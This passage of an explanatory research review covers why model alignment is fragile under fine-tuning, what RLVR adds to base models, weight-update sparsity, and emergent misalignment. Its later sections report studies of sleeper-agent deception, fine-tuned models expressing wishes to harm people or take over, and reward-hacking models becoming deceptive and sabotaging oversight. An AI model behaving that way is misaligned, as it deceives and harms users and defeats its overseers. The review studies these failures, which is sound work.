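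Neither is possible for a very small disturbance. The combined weights already give the lowest total code length for the two datasets together, and near a minimum a tiny step leaves the total almost unchanged. If γ₁′ and γ₂′ are the rates of change for the pretraining and alignment data, then

k γ₁′ + γ₂′ = 0

The factor of k is therefore correct, but the changes for the two datasets must have opposite signs. The published proof gets matching signs because its calculation for the pretraining data drops a term as large as the one it keeps.

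Ji and colleagues' proof also assumes that the weights in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. They name this as the main limitation of their theory. The factor of k doesn't depend on this assumption because it follows from the minimum alone, but the minimum doesn't determine which dataset becomes harder to compress. In the table, the alignment data become harder to compress when the new responses comply and easier when they refuse. If the new data are unrelated to both datasets, as the theorem assumes, they dilute the dominant pretraining data, and on average the alignment data become slightly easier to compress.

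### Joint compression is a poor model of fine-tuning

The factor of k is a ratio of two changes, both of which may be tiny. If the example had ten times as much pretraining data, k would be 1,000, but the same 100 compliant responses would add only 0.00013 bits to each alignment response instead of 0.0013. In Ji and colleagues' proof, the rate of change for the alignment data is also roughly proportional to 1/k. On this theory, a larger pretraining corpus should make alignment *more* stable against a given amount of new data.

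This happens because joint compression mixes each new response with all the earlier data. In practice, developers train in sequence, and fine-tuning leaves out most of the pretraining text. In the example, joint compression raises the refusal rate only from 10% to 10.8%, whereas real SFT could raise it to nearly 90% because the alignment data comes last. Later training on different data could then move the model just as far.

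A simpler explanation for fragile alignment is that a model follows its most recent training data. An experiment supports elasticity only if it shows that moving a model towards its pretrained behaviour is easier than moving it an equal distance in some other direction.

### The test of resistance

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to it.

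To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had the checkpoints answer new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers ("forward alignment") and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers ("inverse alignment"). The training loss was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on the Alpaca instruction dataset, the loss was 0.1589 when the second checkpoint trained on the first's answers and 0.2018 when the first trained on the second's.

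The largest gap is 0.096, but two are under 0.001, one of them 0.1719 against 0.1721. With only one loss reported for each direction, differences that small could easily be noise.

A consistent direction across 27 comparisons is still unlikely to be chance. However, the two directions use different target texts, and the loss on a text has two parts:

loss = entropy of the target answers + KL divergence from the target model

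Only the second part measures how far the model still is from its target. The first part depends on how predictable the answers are, and a checkpoint with less training may give more predictable ones. If the first checkpoint's answers had an entropy of 0.14 and the second's 0.19, the remaining divergence would be about 0.019 going back and 0.012 going forward, so going back would be harder despite its lower loss. Ji and colleagues could separate the two parts by measuring the entropy of each checkpoint's answers.

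The test also never returns a model to its pretrained state, because even its earliest target is a checkpoint already trained on a third of the fine-tuning data.

### The test of rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The pairs of behaviours were writing positive and negative film reviews, and giving safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more examples of the first behaviour started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores dropped steeply at first, which Ji and colleagues attribute to rebound, and then levelled off, which they attribute to resistance near the pretrained state.

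A higher starting point could explain the faster fall, since there is further to go, but not the lower finish. The lower finish may occur because positive and negative film reviews differ in little except sentiment. A model trained on 10,000 positive reviews can already write film reviews, and may need only a few negative ones to switch. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews first, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with the idea that models spring back to their pretrained behaviour.

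The effect grew with model size among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter model showed it too. It also grew with pretraining data. The team compared checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the later checkpoints fell faster at first and then more slowly. The team saw the same trend between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens, and when it used DPO for the second stage.

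These observations help show how quickly alignment can disappear, but they don't confirm the theorem, which predicts the opposite effect of pretraining data on a given disturbance.

### A rebound without pretraining in the formula

In the closest thing to a replication, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families towards one behaviour and then its opposite, repeating each experiment three times. The models quickly returned to their starting scores, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data, so misalignment was as easy to reverse as alignment.

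Their explanation doesn't use the ratio of dataset sizes. In its simplest form, a model gives an aligned answer with probability a. Let C₊ be the sum of the squared probabilities of the different aligned answers, given that the answer is aligned, and let C₋ be the same for the unaligned answers. These sums are close to 1 when the model nearly always uses the same wording, and small when it uses many. Training then changes the probability of an aligned answer through two forces. One comes from the new data, and the other, the rebound force, is

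(1 − a) C₋ − a C₊

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, always with the same sentence, and otherwise complies in one of ten equally likely ways. C₊ is 1 and C₋ is 0.1, so the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.89, which pushes the model strongly away from refusal. If the model instead used ten equally likely refusals, C₊ would be 0.1 and the force would be only −0.08.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of refusals: a single fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, ordinary refusals written by a model, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster. This also happened when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. The researchers can't measure the forces directly in a large model, so they describe their experiments only as consistent with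 the theory.

The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers, not directly on its pretraining, and it pushes against whichever kind of answer dominates. If the new data matched those answers exactly, the two forces would cancel and the model would not change. If this account is right, developers can make alignment more durable by varying the alignment data, without matching the size of the pretraining corpus.

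### Where a model goes under harmless training

Elasticity predicts, more specifically, that unrelated fine-tuning should move a model back towards its own base model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 harmless instructions, selecting those with the largest gradients (the largest pushes on the weights), those with middling gradients, or a random sample. They then measured each model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the original assistant, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

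| Assistant and training examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from assistant | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
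| Llama 3.1 8B, middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, 2.1% of harmful requests had succeeded with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But Llama always stayed much closer to the assistant than to its pretrained version. Its safety got several times worse when it had moved only a small part of the way back, so a loss of safety is not evidence that a model has returned to its pretrained state.

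The pull may also come from the content of the examples. Bach and colleagues found that the large gradients mostly came from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the assistant would have written something longer. Training on these tasks teaches a terse style, which may be closer to how the base model responds. The gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights in parts of the last layer, but the correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the middle layers showed no such pattern.

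Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a rival account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They also found that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning could make models stop refusing, but random examples did about as much damage as those chosen because their gradients conflicted most, or least, with safety training. Bach and colleagues selected examples by the size of the gradient instead, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

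Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They measured sharpness, or how strongly small changes in the weights can affect an output. After fine-tuning, the sharpness for refusals rose about elevenfold in one part of the final layer, while the sharpness for answers to science questions rose by only a fifth. They also decoded the vectors at each layer as if they were the model's final output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it.

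They report that activation patching identifies the final layer as the main cause, but a patch that late doesn't show where the difference arose, as in Laubrock's experiments. Their results on repair are more informative. Training on a few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with a refusal-like phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without any training. By Ji and colleagues' own definition, a model that returns to refusing after so little data is elastic towards *alignment*.

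### Traces of earlier training

Behaviours learned from a small dataset are not always fragile, so dataset size alone does not decide what a model keeps. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Ji and colleagues themselves cite, Hubinger and colleagues taught language models deceptive behaviours that persisted through safety training.

Training can also leave traces after the behaviour it produced has gone. Huang and colleagues tested Gemma models that had been trained on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until their safety scores returned to the starting level. These models still predicted the original safe answers better than the base model did. In one run, the log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 for the base model, −1.152 for a model with 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 for one with 1,024 steps. The last model needed 24% fewer bits than the base model to encode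 the safe answers, although it behaved no more safely. Training on the unsafe answers may account for some of this, since they are also replies to similar requests, but it doesn't obviously explain why the improvement was larger after longer safety training.

Models whose earlier training was longer also relearned the behaviour faster, which resembles the head start that Jain and colleagues found with plot twists. A model that had once learned to misbehave, and then passed the same tests as before, also needed only a few training steps to misbehave again. Huang and colleagues conclude that auditors shouldn't rely on behaviour alone. In terms of the spring analogy, a model can return to its pretrained behaviour without returning to its pretrained state.

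### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make pretrained abilities easier to disturb. Under the spring analogy, they should become harder to disturb, because more pretraining data makes a stiffer spring. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model, on assistant conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. They didn't see this decline in the 7-billion-parameter version with up to 3 trillion tokens.

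To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained very small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Up to a point, the benefit of further pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond it, further pretraining made the noised or fine-tuned model worse.

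They could derive this trade-off exactly in a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise another way to do harm. With d dimensions and noise of variance γ², the loss of the noisy network changes by about

σ (2dγ² − σ)

If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.2, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises the loss by 0.0025 because the harm it allows outweighs its benefit.

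This may explain Ji and colleagues' results with TinyLlama. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to every update, later checkpoints will lose their alignment faster during reverse training, even without any special pull towards pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints towards a new behaviour, unlike both the pretrained and the aligned one, could separate the two explanations. If greater sensitivity is the cause, later checkpoints should move faster in that direction too.

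The sensitivity may come mainly from the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining, rather than from the number of tokens (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*). In the standard theory of gradient descent, training becomes unstable when the sharpness of the loss exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000, so the model can settle in a much narrower valley, where a later step of a given size does more damage.

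SmolLM3's developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that the model's sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same time, as did the angle between the model's representations before and after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens, so the learning rate and the number of tokens may both matter.

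Even when the data and final loss are the same, how much fine-tuning changes a model also depends partly on the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Rofin and colleagues compared 1-billion-parameter models that had reached the same SFT loss. The models trained with higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their representations had rotated further from the base model's.

Developers can also prepare a model for fine-tuning during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that training methods which favour wide valleys in the loss reduce later forgetting in small models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that a stronger penalty on large weights during pretraining improves results after fine-tuning. The penalty that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the lowest loss after fine-tuning,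 so the base model that compresses its training text best isn't necessarily the easiest to adapt.

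## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

In RLVR, a model learns only from answers it wrote itself, so it isn't obvious that it can learn to do anything it couldn't do before.

### One problem, eight answers

Suppose the problem is to add the first 20 odd numbers. The model writes eight solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, 400. Two solutions use a valid method and reach 400. A third makes two mistakes that cancel out, and also reaches 400. The other five give wrong answers. Training makes the three successful solutions more likely and the other five less likely. The flawed solution gets the same reward as the valid ones because the program checks only the final answer.

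If the model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success to learn from, but if it never solves the problem, no group will.

To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails 100 times in a row with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. Its pass@100 is therefore about 87%. Researchers average this over all the problems in a benchmark, and the ranking of two models can then depend on k:

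| Imaginary model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

If the second model solved problem B once in 10,000 attempts instead of never, its average pass@100 would be only 50.5%. With any practical k, this measure can't distinguish an ability a model lacks from one it very rarely uses.

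### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on six maths benchmarks. The RLVR versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

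They also followed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on 2,000 competition maths problems, and tested it on 821 new ones:

| RLVR steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
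| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at k = 256 are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, and they don't always occur. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the model trained for 150 steps beat the base model even at k = 256, by 97.2% to 96.2%. The model trained with one of the study's six reinforcement learning algorithms also scored slightly higher than the base model on both the training problems and the new ones. These results are stronger evidence that RLVR failed to expand the set of problems the model could solve than that RLVR always shrinks that set.

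Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the RLVR model's solutions to two of these problems, so those solutions would have short codes under the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. The drop in program length after post-training can likewise mean that an ability has become easier to reach. The loss of variety fits the fall in effective rank during RLVR.

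By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model at every k. Post-training can therefore expand the set of problems a model can solve when it uses solutions from outside the model.

Researchers still found the same pattern in 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing its most likely next token, solved only after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so this is weak evidence about problems that are hard for it.

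### Longer training and larger models

The early experiments may have stopped too soon. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) review this dispute in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Mingjie Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and ended before the model could explore. In their ProRL project, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps and found new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in pass@k. Yang Chen and colleagues reported pass@k gains for k up to 1,024 with their AceReason-Nemotron model, whose lead was especially persistent on recent coding problems.

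In *Ring-Zero*, the largest open test, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with 1 trillion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the early phase "discovery" and the later one "sharpening". After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 72% for a 104-billion-parameter model after 5,200 steps.

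Tang and colleagues nevertheless call the pretrained model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound", and say the early phase unlocks reasoning that was dormant in the base model. Their measurements don't establish either point. We'd expect pass@1,024 to rise if training made very rare solutions less rare, but also if it combined familiar steps into solutions that the base model would practically never write.

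An average can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable at k = 256 during RLVR, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has about a 54% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so the problem may count as solvable in one test and not in another even if the model stays the same. More convincingly, updating the model only on the hardest problems raised its average pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

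### Do many attempts reward lucky guesses?

The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. One correct answer among 1,024 attempts is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. A smaller reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. By this stricter measure, the RLVR version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k (the number of attempts per problem) up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it had been trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

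They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reason correctly, and those solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for flawed ones. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Correct reasoning earns 0.64 more than average and flawed reasoning earns 0.16 less, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument fails for problems where a bad method gets the right answer more often than a good one. It also doesn't imply that the base model lacked correct reasoning, since it assumes the model already reasons correctly some of the time before training.

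Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. They took 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, read the solutions that reached the correct answer, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They found the same for five of six hard AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess. Luck is even less likely to explain their coding results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' AIME scores, but they don't explain all of the results.

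### Experiments that control every stage

For most base models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. They controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and what its story was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

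The models were pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of this length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on problems of that length and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard didn't have this effect.

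The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the pretraining data. In another experiment, the models were pretrained on long problems in one kind of story but only on two-operation problems in a second kind. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

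With the same total computation, midtraining on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A little reinforcement learning after midtraining gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while performance on the hardest problems improved when most of the computation was used for reinforcement learning.

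These models are tiny and were pretrained only on arithmetic problems, but the experiment still shows how improving old skills can produce a new ability. Suppose a model gets each step right 70% of the time and that errors are independent. It solves a 20-step problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so its pass@128 is only 10%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. Whether this counts as learning something new depends on whether "something" refers to the individual steps or the whole solution.

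*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary models. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and trains with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Some of that gain may come from the teacher, as in distillation, so the result doesn't show what rewards can do by themselves.

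Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula covering both stages to chess experiments. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. The formula also predicts that the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning grows with total computation.

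### How many weights change

RLVR provides some of the best-known evidence that training changes little in the most literal sense, which is that few weights move. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model, 86% did. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

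The changed weights were spread fairly evenly across the layers. When the researchers repeated the training but froze every other weight, they got almost the same model, with equal or better test scores. So few weights seem to change more because the training text is familiar to the model than because the training uses rewards. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

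Rounding accounts for part of this result. Models usually store weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, in which the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039. An increase of less than about 0.002 to a weight of 0.5 is therefore lost. At the learning rate Tang and colleagues used, 0.000002, roughly 1,000 updates in the same direction would be needed to change the stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that about 99% of the stored weights stay the same after a single step, even though nearly all of them receive a gradient. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that an update can change nearly every weight in this copy.

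Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by almost 10% without being counted as changed. With a test suited to bfloat16, *The Path Not Taken* finds that between 36% and 92% of weights stay the same. The lowest figures, 36% and 38%, come from models that were trained for especially long. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear. But rounding can't explain why five models that started from the same weights and were trained on different data tended to change the same weights. The paper attributes this to the structure that pretraining leaves in the weights.

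Researchers disagree about where most of the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most are in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly all layers.

### Why a sparse update can have large effects

Even 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, and some weights matter far more than others. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked weights by how strongly a small change in each one affects the probability of the model's own answers:

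Fᵢ = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Researchers selected the highest-ranked 0.1% of weights in a small Qwen model before training, then trained only those weights with reinforcement learning. The model's score on a maths benchmark rose 85% as much as when all its weights were trained. Training the top 5% gave 99% of the full gain.

They argue that most weights have low sensitivity because changing a weight often affects the likely next tokens in the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that makes drinks in general more likely raises the probability of both "tea" and "coffee", so it hardly affects the choice between them. A model's own answers consist mostly of such likely tokens, so training on them keeps the gradients for many weights small.

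Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If an update makes every token of a 1,000-token solution 1% more likely, the whole solution becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The model can therefore go from almost never writing a solution to writing it often, even though its prediction at each position has barely changed.

### Reinforcement learning in frontier systems

Developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than in the experiments of early 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the company Cursor used more computation for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model.

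The clearest comparison is between two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models that compress text about equally well can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Huang and colleagues found a close relationship between compression and benchmark scores in base models, but it doesn't extend to models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

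Some of o3's advantage comes from writing long reasoning before it answers, and a base model might make up part of the difference if given many attempts. Outsiders can't test this because OpenAI hasn't released the base models. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more reinforcement learning also lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of computation when answering. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) adds that some recent models keep improving when they get more computation per task than they ever used in training.

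The early conclusion still holds for short training on problems that a base model can sometimes solve, where RLVR mostly makes success more reliable, but it isn't a general limit on frontier systems. These systems carry out tasks with hundreds of dependent steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need more than a billion attempts, on average, to complete 200 steps in a row. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99.5% per step, it completes all 200 more than a third of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even if the model had already learned each step in pretraining.

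This also affects proposals to slow AI development by limiting pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

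## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's whole character

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

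Their control models, trained on secure code or on insecure code with an educational framing, didn't show the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The latter still learned to produce vulnerabilities, so learning to write bad code isn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to depend on what the bad code implies about whoever wrote it.

### Bad advice and bad rewards

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or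 unethical.

Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. One model, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When the researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and once 75% were wrong for code.

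Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Rewards carry very little information, so the researchers suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

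Other researchers have produced the effect with very small changes to the weights, even with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found the effect in 14-billion-parameter models, which gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

These datasets are artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

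### A toxic character among the features

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle-layer activations for pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features. They chose 1,000 features that had become more active on the test questions after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

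The strongest feature, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

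This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models use something they learned in pretraining. It is weaker evidence that they use nothing else, because a dictionary built from pretraining text would probably miss any new features. The features also don't form a single malicious persona. The toxic feature made models recommend illegal acts without making them less accurate, while one of the sarcasm features did reduce their accuracy.

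The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% of answers, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

### Erosion or a new character?

According to the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. On this view, the model loses what alignment training taught it, as models seem to when they stop refusing dangerous requests after harmless fine-tuning.

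The erosion of safety training doesn't explain emergent misalignment well. Training on correct answers changes the weights too, but it didn't make the models malicious. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion therefore can't be the whole cause, though it may add to the effect in ordinary assistants.

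### Choosing among characters

The persona selection model offers an explanation. Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence about which of the characters learned in pretraining the Assistant is. A training example raises the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowers the probability of the others:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Suppose a model considers three characters for the Assistant and sees three answers in a row with a vulnerability that nobody asked for. These numbers are imaginary:

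| Character | Probability before | Chance of adding a vulnerability | Probability after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 98.9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Careless programmer | 1% | 20% | 13.5% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 80% | 86.3% |

A saboteur would also give malicious answers to other questions, so the misalignment spreads. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would provide it, so the answers are no longer evidence about which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues report that rewriting the training prompts to request insecure code, which developers call inoculation prompting, prevents broad misalignment.

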